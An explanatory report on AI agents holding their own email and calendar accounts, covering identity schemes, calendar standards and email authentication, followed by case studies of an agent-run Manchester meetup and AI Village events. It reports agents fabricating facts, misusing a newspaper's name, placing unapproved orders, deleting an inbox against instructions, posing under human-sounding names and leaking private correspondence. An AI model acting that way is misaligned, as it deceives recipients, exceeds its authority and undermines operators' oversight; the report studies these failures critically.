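# AI agents with their own email addresses and calendars: accountability, impersonation and unintended commitments

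## What it means for an AI agent to have its own account

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes text, and a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands (search this mailbox, send this message, create this event), carries them out and feeds the results back. The loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can switch it off. Many agents handle email through a person's account. In 2025 and 2026 some operators instead gave agents their own accounts, with an email address, a calendar and sometimes an entry in the company directory. Those agents write to strangers, send invitations and accept meetings under their own names.

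Anyone who receives a message or invitation from an AI agent's account has to work out who is responsible for the agent's actions, who or what wrote the message, and who is bound by any promises in it. The answers depend a good deal on how the agent signs in and what information about a sender email and calendar formats can include.

### Three ways to reach a mailbox

Microsoft distinguishes three ways an agent can act in Microsoft 365, its office suite: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user identity.

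An agent that acts on behalf of a user has delegated access, which means it works inside that person's account with permissions the person already holds, and its actions appear as the person's. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a scheme in which the user must first consent. Office workers delegated access to one another long before agents existed. Microsoft's *Create Outlook events in a shared or delegated calendar* gives an example in which an employee opens a colleague's calendar, creates an event there and sends the invitation to two other people on the colleague's behalf.

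With application access, a program signs in with its own credentials instead of relying on a signed-in person, and an administrator decides in advance what it may access. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* gives the example of an internal application that adds events to employees' calendars. An administrator can set this up so that the employees never see a consent screen. To access a particular calendar, according to Google, the program's "service account" impersonates a user, whose email address the developer supplies. "Impersonate" is a technical term here and doesn't imply deceit. One developer complained on Google Issue Tracker that a service account could create, edit and delete events, but that inviting anyone produced an error because service accounts cannot invite attendees without domain-wide delegation.

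An agent with its own user identity has its own address instead of using someone else's. Microsoft calls its version the "agent's user account" and describes it as a subtype of user identity. Services that accept only users will accept it. It can have a mailbox, hold licences and join groups, and it inherits the permissions of the groups it joins. It has no password and can sign in only through its one parent agent identity. It cannot hold privileged administrator roles. One use Microsoft suggests is an AI sales representative with a real mailbox, a listing in the company's address list and a human manager in the organisation chart. Most agents don't need such an account, and Microsoft advises against creating one unless the agent has to act as a user or reach systems that only users can reach.

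Much of the web treats control of a mailbox as proof of identity. A service asks for an email address at registration, sends it a link or short code, and lets in whoever uses it. An agent that reads its own mailbox can therefore often open accounts elsewhere, pass later login checks and reset passwords without a person's involvement. With delegated access, the code would go to a person's inbox and the new account would be in that person's name. Vendors can block some ways of signing in. Microsoft, for example, does not let agent identities use its sign-in pages, which rules out single sign-on (the "sign in with your work account" button), but this restriction does not affect services that email a code.

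Once somebody copies an agent's address into a group email thread, every "reply all" reaches the agent too, and people who join later may not realize that one of the names on the list belongs to software.

### How a calendar invitation travels

Ruth, who works for a small firm, wants to meet Omar, a supplier at another company, for thirty minutes on Thursday. Their calendar programs may come from different makers, but both follow iCalendar, a pair of internet standards from 2009. RFC 5545 defines the format of an event, and RFC 5546, *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009), defines the messages that calendars exchange about it. The exchange works roughly as follows.

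1. Ruth's program creates the event. It has a unique identifier, a start time, an organiser (Ruth) and an attendee (Omar), whose status begins as "needs action".
2. The program sends Omar a REQUEST, which normally travels as a calendar attachment to an ordinary email.
3. Omar's program looks for the identifier in his calendar. If it finds none, this is a new event. If the event is already there and the message has a higher revision number, Ruth has rescheduled.
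4. Omar answers, and his program sends back a REPLY that sets his status to accepted, declined or tentative. He can also name a delegate.
5. Ruth's program updates the master copy. Omar can propose changes to it but cannot make them. If Ruth calls the meeting off, her program sends a CANCEL.

Some programs put a new event into the recipient's calendar at step 3, before he has answered anything. Daboo left that choice to whoever writes the software and pointed out the risk: a sender could flood a calendar with requests until no free time remained. The remedy he recommended was a control that limits which sources a calendar accepts. (Automatic placement matters for another reason as well, since the text of an invitation can hold instructions aimed at an agent that reads it.)

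An agent with its own account takes part in this exchange the same way Ruth does. Nylas, a company that sells developers access to email and calendars, offers agent accounts that send a REQUEST when the agent hosts a meeting and a REPLY when it accepts an invitation. Nylas says in its guide that recipients on Google, Microsoft and Apple calendars will see a normal invitation. In *How Agent Calendars Speak ICS to Google and Microsoft*, a developer post for Nylas, Muhammad warns that an agent that answers an invitation by emailing "sounds good!" doesn't update anyone's calendar, because only the formal REPLY does that.

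### Whether an invitation can identify its sender as software

Two fields in the iCalendar format look as though they might do this job. One is SENT-BY, which names the calendar user acting on behalf of the organiser or attendee and must contain an email address, according to *Sent By*, the passage of RFC 5545 that defines it. In an example reproduced in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2010), the field contains Jan Doe's address in a response for an attendee named John Smith. SENT-BY could therefore reveal that another account sent Ruth's invitation, but an email address can't show whether a human or a program runs that account.

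*Calendar User Type*, from RFC 5545, lists five values for the CUTYPE field: INDIVIDUAL, GROUP, RESOURCE (a physical resource), ROOM and UNKNOWN. If the sender leaves the field out, it defaults to INDIVIDUAL, so an agent whose software never mentions CUTYPE formally counts as an individual.

An operator who wants to label an agent accurately has only poor alternatives. UNKNOWN would be true but uninformative, and RESOURCE would group the agent with equipment such as projectors. The standard permits experimental values, so an operator could invent one for agents, but a receiving program that doesn't recognise the value must treat it as UNKNOWN. Microsoft's *2.2.8 [RFC5545] Section 3.2.3, Calendar User Type*, which covers Outlook from 2007 to 2019, records that those versions ignore every value except RESOURCE and ROOM on import, and ignore the field entirely when it describes the organiser.

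No official value for software has appeared since. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's official list, *iCalendar Element Registries* (2009), still had the same five types when it was updated in March 2026. *JSCalendar* (Jenkins and Stepanek, 2026), a draft revision of a newer calendar format, offers individual, group, location and resource. It defines an individual as "a single person" and a resource as something non-human, such as a projector. An agent might count as a resource on a generous reading, though the draft plainly wasn't written with agents in mind.

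*vCard KIND:application* (Saint-Andre, 2011) extended the standard for electronic address cards with a value for cards that represent software, including "an automated software bot". Such a card can also give contact details for the person who maintains the program. Calendar invitations have no equivalent, so an operator who wants to disclose that an account belongs to an AI agent has to use free text, such as by naming the account "Ada (AI assistant)" or adding an explanation to the event description.

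### What email authentication vouches for

Daboo's protocol does not check who sent an invitation and leaves that to the system carrying the message, usually email. Email has three widely used checks, all of which concern the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the delivering machine is on it. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies against a key that the signing domain has published. Neither method by itself checks the domain in the "From" line that a reader sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires that domain to match one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

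Suppose Omar's server runs all three checks and Ruth's invitation passes. Omar then has good evidence that the message came through a system her firm authorised, but no evidence that Ruth wrote it, because the firm's server signs messages she types, messages an agent writes in her mailbox and messages from the agent's own address in the same way. Passing also doesn't show that the sender is honest, since a fraudster can register a lookalike domain and set up all three checks for it.

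The domain's usefulness to Omar also depends on who owns it. A company's own domain at least points to the company. But Nylas lets developers try an agent account on a subdomain that Nylas provides, and free webmail addresses also use the provider's domain. In those cases the authenticated domain identifies the provider but not the operator.

Recipients also can't be sure from an email's wording whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Developers have tools that mark machine-written content, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, note that people can remove, forge or degrade those marks with fairly simple processing. An email without a mark may therefore still be machine-written.

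### One meeting, booked three ways

Suppose an AI agent books Ruth's half-hour meeting with Omar. In the version where the agent has its own account, her firm has named it "Ada Finch". Nothing in the invitation shows that Ada is software.

| How the agent gets in | What Omar sees | What the firm's logs show | Who appears to have promised to attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated access | An invitation from Ruth | Ruth's account, with the agent's identifier if the firm registered the agent | Ruth |
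| Application access | An invitation from Ruth, or from a shared mailbox | The application's identifier, with no signed-in user | Ruth, who may not know about it, or the team behind the mailbox |
| Own account | An invitation from Ada Finch at Ruth's firm | The agent's account, labelled as an agent | Ada Finch, and behind her perhaps the firm |

The logs column applies only if the system distinguishes agents from people. Microsoft's audit records now include fields for the type of agent that acted, its application and the template it came from. If Ruth had just given the agent her password, the log would show only Ruth.

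A commitment is a statement or act on which a recipient may reasonably rely. Omar keeps Thursday at ten free and perhaps turns down another call, so the invitation is a commitment even though no money changes hands. Because Ada sent it, it is less clear who made the commitment. Calendar etiquette suggests that whoever sends an invitation will attend, but Daboo's protocol deliberately separates the organiser from the attendees so that an assistant can arrange a meeting that someone else chairs. If Ada lists Ruth as an attendee, Ruth's status stays at "needs action" until she replies, and formally she has promised nothing. If Ada lists only Omar, there may be nobody coming to meet him. Whether the law would hold the firm to Ada's word depends on apparent authority, the rule that can hold a principal to the powers it led others to believe its representative had.

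Impersonation means passing for someone else, which can happen in several ways in the example. In the delegated version, the agent passes for Ruth, especially if it adds a chatty note in her style. In the own-account version, it passes for a human colleague who doesn't exist. An outsider could also pass for the firm by sending Omar an invitation from "Ada Finch" at a lookalike domain. Omar has never met Ada, so he has nothing to compare the invitation with.

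Accountability means that someone can trace an action to an identifiable person or organisation that must explain it and put it right. The firm can look Ada up in its logs, but Omar can't read them. He has only a name and a domain, and unless the firm tells him, he doesn't know to ring Ruth when nobody joins the call.

### The case for an own account, and the case against

Privacy is the most natural reason for individual users to give an agent its own account. The blogger heyjonny, in *My AI agent gets his own calendar*, shares his private calendar only with his girlfriend. He didn't want his agent to know everything in it or to risk the agent making a mess there. So he and the agent built a separate calendar, which the agent maintains and he subscribes to on his phone. The separate calendar doesn't send invitations, so he got privacy and protection from damage without giving the agent an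 address that sends messages to strangers.

In a company, having its own account keeps the agent out of Ruth's mailbox, since it starts with access only to what people share with it. That access grows as people share more. In its comparison of the patterns, Microsoft calls the access "persistent, accumulative" and warns that anyone who can talk to the agent may get answers drawn from everything it can see, unless guardrails prevent it. If a colleague forwards Ada a price list in March, its contents may appear in a reply to a customer in June. Microsoft recommends starting with non-sensitive material.

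Attribution is a stronger argument. If each agent has its own identity, a firm can tell from its logs which agent did what, and it can disable one agent without affecting the others. Delegated access is easy enough to revoke too, but the agent's messages remain mixed with Ruth's, and someone may have to sort out which were hers. Separate identities help with attribution only if someone checks the logs, and agent sign-ins can be scattered across four types of log. Microsoft also warns that monitoring rules written before agent accounts existed miss agent sign-ins because they don't recognise the new labels. The firm has to update those rules, which Microsoft estimates is a small job.

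Agents with their own accounts are also less separate than they appear. In Microsoft's design, the credentials belong to a "blueprint", a shared template from which a firm creates its agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that an attacker who obtains a blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent made from it. Using a different blueprint for each team would limit the damage.

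An administrator can easily shut down an agent by deleting its account, but this can cause problems for people outside the firm. Muhammad warns developers that if an agent deletes an event without notifying the guests, the event stays in their calendars and they turn up to a meeting the agent no longer has on record. Deleting the account carries the same risk for every meeting the agent was hosting, because only the organiser, or someone acting for the organiser, may cancel an event. Daboo's protocol includes the suggestion that, if the organiser has gone, the attendees sort it out among themselves by other means.

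The main argument against giving an agent its own account is that strangers then have to judge a new actor. When Ruth sends Omar an invitation, he can rely on having dealt with her before, but an invitation from Ada comes from an unfamiliar name at a familiar domain, and he has to find out what Ada is. Some vendors present the resemblance to a person as a selling point. The Nylas guide, for example, says that participants "accept or decline as if they'd booked with a human". The operator gets the private mailbox, the clean log and the off switch, while Omar gets very little unless the firm tells him that Ada is software and names a person he can call, which would take two lines in the invitation. Delegated access can leave Omar even less informed, however, because an invitation in Ruth's name gives him no reason to ask whether software sent it.

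## The Manchester meetup organised by an agent called Gaskell

In March 2026 three people gave an AI agent called Gaskell an email address, LinkedIn login details and the task of arranging a meetup in Manchester. Gaskell sent them instructions over the chat service Discord, and they carried out most of them. About 50 people came to the event on 1 April. The Guardian reported that Gaskell invented details about a journalist's work, used the newspaper's name in emails to potential sponsors, ordered catering that nobody had approved and promised food that never came.

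Gaskell ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026). It can act without waiting for a prompt, and it is most useful when it has full access to its owner's inbox, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. Gaskell's operators gave it its own email address, so its emails reached people under the name of an organiser they had never dealt with.

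### From the first emails to the event

Gaskell emailed a Guardian reporter an invitation to the meetup that included details it had made up about her work. Gaskell told her that no human approved its decisions. It also enquired about a venue and wrote to about two dozen potential sponsors, citing the Guardian's interest in the event.

A reporter at the news site Semafor also received a pitch, from an account that identified itself as an AI agent. The reporter tested the agent by asking for the first 100 digits of pi, which it supplied, and then asked whether other reporters had received the same "exclusive". The agent said they had. Offering an exclusive to several journalists is a basic mistake in public relations, and a human publicist would probably have been less willing to admit it.

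Gaskell then tried to order £1,426.20 worth of catering. It had no payment card or telephone, so it relied on people to make payments and calls, and they stopped the order.

The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), advertised a free evening at the Motel One hotel near the Royal Exchange, from five until nine. Gaskell was scheduled to give the opening remarks at six and later to answer questions the audience submitted through an app. Five people were to give talks and demonstrations in between, including the founder of a company that builds software for estate agents and a consultant speaking on "Agent-Oriented Architecture". A raffle and an open-mic session were to follow.

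Despite Gaskell's mistakes, the meetup happened, with a real venue and audience. The mistakes affected different people, and the operators' precautions worked against only one mistake, so it isn't enough to call the agent unreliable.

### Using the Guardian's name

The reporter knew her own work, so she was best placed to notice that Gaskell had invented details of it. The sponsors had no such advantage. An email that cites a national newspaper's interest suggests publicity, which is a large part of what a sponsor pays for. A journalist who answers an odd invitation from a machine has shown some interest, but a sponsor told of that interest could easily think the newspaper planned to cover the event.

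Any sponsor who gave money or goods on that understanding would have relied on a claim about the Guardian that the newspaper hadn't made. The Guardian's reputation was also at risk, because Gaskell was using it to raise support, and the newspaper could correct the impression only if it found out.

OpenClaw Manchester lists Motel One, the data-platform company Upstash and the consultancy Equal Experts as its sponsors. It isn't clear that the Guardian's name influenced any of them. Motel One was hosting the event and Equal Experts had an employee on the programme, so both had other reasons to be involved.

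A sponsor could have checked by asking the newspaper, but it would have been easier for the operators to read the emails before they went out. The two dozen sponsorship requests were presumably much alike and would have taken a few minutes to read. Nothing in Gaskell's set-up required anyone to do this. Gaskell had no card or telephone, but it needed only its email account to write to sponsors.

### The catering order

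The order exposed both the caterer and the operators to financial loss. A caterer who takes an order at face value may buy ingredients, book staff and turn away other work. For the operators, £1,426.20 comes to more than £28 for each of the roughly 50 people who eventually attended, and entry was free. Whether the order would bind anyone is a separate legal question.

The caterer could have asked for a deposit or the name of the person paying. The operators were able to catch the order because Gaskell couldn't pay. An agent with a stored card might have completed the purchase before anyone looked at Discord.

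This barrier didn't depend on Gaskell following an instruction, because Gaskell would have no card even if it ignored everything it was told about spending. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, described a safeguard that did depend on an instruction. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but according to Krebs on Security it began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway. She sent orders to stop from her phone, which didn't work, and had to rush to the computer where the agent was running. The agent was technically able to act without her confirmation, so the instruction alone couldn't prevent the deletions.

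Withholding the card makes the agent a less useful event organiser, because every legitimate purchase then needs a person. A card with a low limit would be a compromise, but a limit high enough for real catering would probably have let this order through. Even without a card, an email could have been enough to start the work if the caterer invoiced after the event.

### The food that never came

Gaskell had promised food, but there was none. The event ran from five until nine in the evening, so a guest who expected to eat there might well have skipped dinner.

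The website mentions drinks and networking but no food, so anyone who relied on it alone had no particular reason to expect a meal. The promise of food was also harder to catch because it had gone out through another channel, and a person checking the website for mistakes would have found nothing to correct.

The three humans were the only people who could have known both that Gaskell had promised food and that no food was coming. Not having a card didn't stop Gaskell from promising food, since a promise costs nothing. If anything, the safeguard on spending made this failure more likely. If Gaskell offered food while the order was still going ahead, the offer was sensible when made and became false when the order was stopped. If Gaskell made the offer afterwards, it either didn't have the information that the order had been stopped or didn't use it. In both cases, somebody also needed to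 check what guests had been told and send a correction.

A human organiser who cancels the catering usually remembers having advertised it. Here, the agent had promised the catering but people cancelled the order, so they also needed to find out who had been counting on it.

### What Gaskell disclosed when asked for its logs

The Semafor reporter also asked Gaskell which other journalists it had contacted. It refused, saying that media lists were confidential to the team. When the reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell supplied them, and they included the names of the reporters it had contacted and some of their email exchanges. Gaskell also disclosed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

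This was a different kind of failure because the information was apparently accurate and it exposed the other journalists. They had written to an event organiser and had no reason to think that a competitor could read their replies by asking for them.

Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old Manchester Metropolitan University student behind the project, gave Semafor two explanations. He said that the "context window", the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is very small, and that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation. The second explanation fits the exchange better, and a larger context window wouldn't obviously have helped. Gaskell had just applied a rule about confidential media lists to refuse a request for one, so the rule was still in its context, but it then granted a request for logs that contained the same names.

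A more dependable remedy would be to keep the logs where the agent that answers the press can't read them, in line with Microsoft's warning about what such agents may reveal. Krebs on Security describes a cruder version of the problem, found by Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living. When users left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet through a configuration mistake, outsiders could download months of private messages. The Semafor reporter obtained less material, but did so just by asking, without any such mistake.

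Gaskell's logs are useful evidence about the meetup, but they are less reliable than an audit log taken directly from the system. An audit log records which account did what, and it is valuable because the agent can't edit it. The reporter received this material through Gaskell, and a language model asked for its logs may copy real records, summarise them or produce text that only looks like a log. The amount in Gaskell's disclosure matches the Guardian's figure to the pound, so the order was probably real, but the match doesn't show which agent placed it.

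### Where the two news reports differ

The Guardian describes one agent, Gaskell, which placed the catering order itself. Semafor describes Gaskell as one of seven agents overseen by three humans, and reports that a different agent placed the order and lost its email access as a result. Both mention three humans and give the same price, to the pound.

Which agent placed the order matters for accountability. If Gaskell did, an agent that had overstepped its authority kept writing to reporters afterwards. If another agent did, the operators identified the right account and cut it off, as separate accounts are meant to allow.

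Neither version is clearly more reliable. Semafor's is more detailed, but the detail about the other agent came from Gaskell, which had also invented parts of a journalist's career. OpenClaw Manchester names no agent except Gaskell, though a promotional page would have little reason to list the rest of the team. Several agents may also have worked under one public name, with people outside the project calling all of them Gaskell. The caterer had only an email to go on and could not have known whether more than one agent was involved.

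### How much of the organising Gaskell did

The website's claim that Gaskell organised and coordinated the meetup "entirely" seems inconsistent with the rest of the evidence. Three people gave Gaskell its task and its accounts, did most of what it asked, and controlled the money and the telephone. Other people gave the talks.

Gaskell's helpers could refuse its instructions, which is a better reason to doubt the claim than their doing the physical work. Human event directors also ask other people to carry chairs and ring suppliers, and are still considered the organisers. The helpers carried out most, but not all, of Gaskell's instructions, and they stopped the largest purchase on record. An instruction that the recipient is free to ignore is closer to a proposal, and the helpers did a good part of running this event by choosing which proposals to act on.

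Gaskell's own statements are also hard to reconcile. It told the Guardian's reporter that no human approved its decisions, but it told Semafor that an agent had lost its email because it ordered food without approval. Read charitably, both could be true if nobody approved the emails in advance but people stepped in when money was involved. In that case, the first statement would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether there was a person to complain to.

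Gaskell's mistakes suggest that it wrote and sent its own mail with little or no review, and that its autonomy wasn't just a publicity stunt. Three people trying to promote an event are unlikely to have chosen to praise a journalist for work she hadn't done, offer an exclusive to several reporters at once and then hand over the correspondence. The operators may still have exaggerated Gaskell's role without inventing it. They had a reason to, since an event that an AI organised alone is a better story than one it helped with, and the story may have drawn some of the audience.

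The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, places OpenClaw between modest automation and extravagant visions of automated workers. It says such tools remain constrained by their permissions, the other tools they can reach and the guardrails that people set. That describes Gaskell fairly well. It could use email almost freely but had almost no control over money, and it needed only email to give sponsors and guests false impressions.

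The claim of autonomy also made it harder for people who received Gaskell's messages to tell who was responsible, even when Gaskell said plainly that it was an AI agent, as it did to Semafor. The website calls Gaskell "Organiser & Host", and Nazir's name doesn't appear in its programme or its list of speakers. A guest who wanted to know about the food, or a sponsor who wanted to check the Guardian's involvement, would naturally have written to the organiser, which was the same agent that had made the claim.

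## Two public events organised by the AI Village agents

The two news reports about Gaskell differ on which agent ordered the catering. Such questions are easier to settle in the AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies share a group chat that the public can watch. AI Digest, a charity that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, has run the project every weekday since April 2025. The agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park in June 2025, and a newer set of agents organised another in a hired venue in the city a year later.

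### Accounts, memory and supervision in the Village

AI Digest co-founder Adam Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that each agent gets its own computer, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. On each turn a server sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the agent's own notes and the latest events.

The agents need notes because their context windows are limited. After every 40 actions or so, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent then starts a new session with the notes but without the full earlier conversation. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

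Staff set the goals and typically send one to four further messages a week. Until August 2025, viewers could also post in the chat, and they variously helped, distracted and trolled the agents. AI Digest then closed the chat to the public. It now also tells agents to get staff approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first, because the agents often overestimated how valuable their unsolicited messages would be to recipients.

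### Twenty-six days looking for a venue

The 2025 goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Three of the four agents, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed throughout. AI Digest replaced the fourth twice in the first eight days, from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini and then to Claude Opus 4. The agents wrote an interactive science-fiction story called "Resonance", in which the audience would vote on what happened next.

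o3 had the main responsibility for finding a venue. It invented a budget and began searching as if the money existed. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Sonnet got as far as negotiating with one venue before it learned that the price was $7,500. The venue's staff were spending time on a customer with no money at all, and they could hardly have guessed this from its emails.

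The agents then tried free venues. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by a Claude model, lists refusals and obstacles such as permits and a requirement for charity status. Oakland's public library had a suitable free room but closed at 5:30 on Saturdays, and the agents planned to start at seven. Binksmith eventually told them to stop looking, pick a public park and not get a permit. o3 chose Dolores Park.

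Because of his instruction, the agents did not have to make the kind of commitment they had failed to arrange, since a gathering in a park needed no contract or deposit. It also means that it was AI Digest that decided to go without a permit.

### How an invented mailing list became a shared "fact"

With the park chosen, Sonnet made a sign-up form and began promoting the event. o3 then told Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people, which didn't exist. Sonnet responded by creating an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that there had never been any.

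The way the agents store memories helps explain why the error lasted. o3 made its claim in an ordinary chat message, and the other agents, which tended to take one another's claims at face value, copied it into their notes. In later sessions each agent would find the list in its own notes, probably without the exchange that would have shown where the idea came from. Four sets of matching notes could look like four independent confirmations, although all of them went back to o3. Sonnet's file made this worse, because an agent that searched for the list could now find a file with the right name.

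Binksmith gave much the same diagnosis in a message to the agents five days before the event, saying that one of them had probably hallucinated the sign-ups and "then you all recorded it to your memory". A correction in the chat doesn't by itself delete those notes, so each agent also has to revise its own. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent that joined the Village later, on this difficulty: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

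While searching, the agents also began to compile a real list. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the missing file from its mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the Village helpdesk. Sonnet's version included three venue contacts, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets. None of these contacts had signed up for anything. If an agent had sent them an update meant for subscribers, they would have received unsolicited mail because of a list o3 made up.

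Meanwhile, real people were signing up, although the agents had trouble producing a form that outsiders could open, partly because o3 kept sharing incomplete links. Two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 checked the form itself and found eight responses.

AI Digest could trace the false list to o3 because the agents had separate accounts and the server recorded the chat they worked in. This helps with accountability after the fact, but it did little to stop the error because the agents relied on their own notes from day to day.

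### Which accounts the agents could open, and under what names

The agents opened their own accounts on Twitter, the design site Canva and the shared-document service Etherpad. When venues didn't answer their emails, the agents tried to get accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio so they could make calls, though they had no working way to speak or listen.

An email address was often not enough, because some services also required a phone number or personal identification. Partiful, an invitation site, blocked o3 by requiring a code sent by text message. Most of the agents also failed the picture tests in which a user has to select every image of, say, a bus. The Claude models tended to hesitate even to tick the box labelled "I'm not a robot". Viewers in the chat sometimes coached agents through the tests.

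Two agents took names that could pass for a person's. Sonnet called itself Claude Sinclair, and o3 briefly went by Olivia Zhao. o3 also claimed to have a mobile phone, according to *PRIMARY HOPE*, Larissa Schiavo's account of hosting the event. A venue manager who heard from an Olivia Zhao with a phone would have had good reason to expect a human. Schiavo knew she was dealing with an AI because the email she received was signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" and referred to "the AI team".

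### The evening in Dolores Park

Schiavo volunteered on 17 June, the day before the event, after seeing Sonnet's tweet asking for someone to lead it. Sonnet emailed her within 15 minutes with the time, the place and her duties, and asked whether she could chat that day. She sent three replies that afternoon and heard nothing, because the agents ran for only two hours a day and were offline. She decided to go anyway. The slides with the story reached her at 6:08 the next evening, 22 minutes before she was due at the park.

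Claude Opus 4 had separately emailed two people from the sign-up list to ask for the same help, and both had said yes, so three people had agreed to do one job. An organiser with several agents needs a way to keep the agents' invitations consistent, particularly when each agent has its own mailbox and may not see what the others have arranged.

AI Digest counted 23 guests, while Schiavo gave figures of "20-odd" and "25 or so". Most were people she knew. One attendee had reportedly flown in from Austin, Texas, although the event had no confirmed host until the day before. Schiavo read the story aloud and the audience voted. When one of the votes led to a section that made no sense, the agents edited the slides while everyone waited.

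Afterwards the agents tried to order her a cheese pizza as a thank-you, going from one delivery site to the next without a credit card. By coincidence, a man from a running group picnicking nearby then offered the audience some spare cheese pizzas. The agents' own attempts failed, and there was no food at Gaskell's meetup either.

The agents next sent attendees a survey that asked, among other things, what flavour of cake they would like at a follow-up event. The survey led attendees to expect a cake, which the agents couldn't buy either. Schiavo, a volunteer, offered to pay for one, along with plates and cutlery.

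### What the human organiser took over in 2026

On 8 June 2026 Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest gave four newer agents a week to organise any event they liked, as long as it was at a San Francisco venue and humans could attend. The agents were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 joined them the next day. They had Schiavo's help for the week and a budget of $1,000, which she would spend at their request. In her message, Tekofsky gave Schiavo the right to push back on their plans.

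Tekofsky's message appears in full in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), but the rest of that page is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. AI Digest's list of its articles, *Interactive AI explainers*, includes a story about the 2025 event but none about the 2026 event. People also described the 2025 event, so comparing their accounts with the model-written summary of it gives some idea of how reliable such pages are. That summary gives the right place and date and roughly the right attendance. But it puts the search for the mailing list a week before the choice of park, whereas the recap puts it afterwards, and the date of Binksmith's message fits the recap better. The 2026 summary is therefore probably right in outline but less reliable in its details.

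According to that summary, Schiavo offered the agents two venues on the first day. They chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement. She also did the shopping, went to the printer's and tested the equipment in the room.

This arrangement left the agents unable in practice to commit anyone to a contract or a purchase. They decided what they wanted, and a person who could refuse made the commitment. Whether Schiavo signed for herself or for AI Digest, the venue had a human signature and someone to call. Gaskell's helpers could also refuse its requests, but they stopped the catering only after an agent had tried to order it, whereas in San Francisco a purchase couldn't start without Schiavo.

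The agents could still create expectations without spending anything. They drafted the programme, the flyers and text for a newsletter. The approval rule that Binksmith describes doesn't cover replies to people who write to an agent first, so an agent answering a guest's question could have promised a meal as easily as Gaskell did. Schiavo was buying the supplies and running the evening, so she was well placed to notice a promise that nobody was going to keep.

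Her role also didn't settle which agent was responsible for what. Half an hour before the doors opened, two spam entries appeared on a web page where guests would post their work. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was looking after the page, had paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent that AI Digest had assigned to a different goal, found the moderation key in a configuration file and hid the entries. This helped, but a shared key can undo the benefit of separate accounts. If a system records only that someone used the key, nobody can tell from the log which agent it was.

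### Missed cues and a coat hanger

More than 70 people signed up for the event on 13 June, and 15 came. Claude Fable 5 was absent because Anthropic had suspended all access to the model in response to a US export-control directive. The other agents learned of the suspension that day. An operator can normally decide when to switch off its own agent, but here the model's supplier made that decision, so AI Digest couldn't have kept a promise that Fable would appear.

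The four agents were each supposed to welcome the guests with one line. When Schiavo gave the cue, Claude Opus 4.8 was updating its notes and took 69 seconds to respond. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the command that turned text into speech, and Schiavo had to call Kimi K2.6 twice. In a later demonstration Kimi went silent again, so Opus covered for it. Kimi later said the second silence happened because it had stopped to update its memory.

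The summary nevertheless cites the welcome as evidence that the agents are "excellent at sequential coordination", but its own description of the welcome doesn't support that conclusion.

A one-minute delay rarely matters in email, but it does when a room full of people is waiting. The same problem had come up in 2025, when Sonnet asked Schiavo to chat and was then offline when she answered. An agent's calendar can accept a meeting for half past seven even if the agent won't be running or free to respond then, so the operator has to check that the agent's working hours and pauses fit the appointments it makes.

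Later an attendee called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked the agents what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. The agents' limited view of the room may excuse the wrong answers, but they should not have sounded so confident. The audience could see the hanger and hear that the answers conflicted, whereas the invented mailing list had been harder to correct because the agents all agreed on it.

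### What a comparison of the two events can show

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at the event | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 |
| Time | 33 days, 48 "agent hours" | Six days, 36 "agent hours" |
| Money | None, though o3 invented a budget | $1,000, which Schiavo controlled |
| Human help | Staff, viewers in the chat, and Schiavo from the day before | Staff, and Schiavo all week |
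| Place | Public park, no permit | Hired venue |
| Known sign-ups | Eight, two days before | More than 70 |
| Guests | 23 | 15 |

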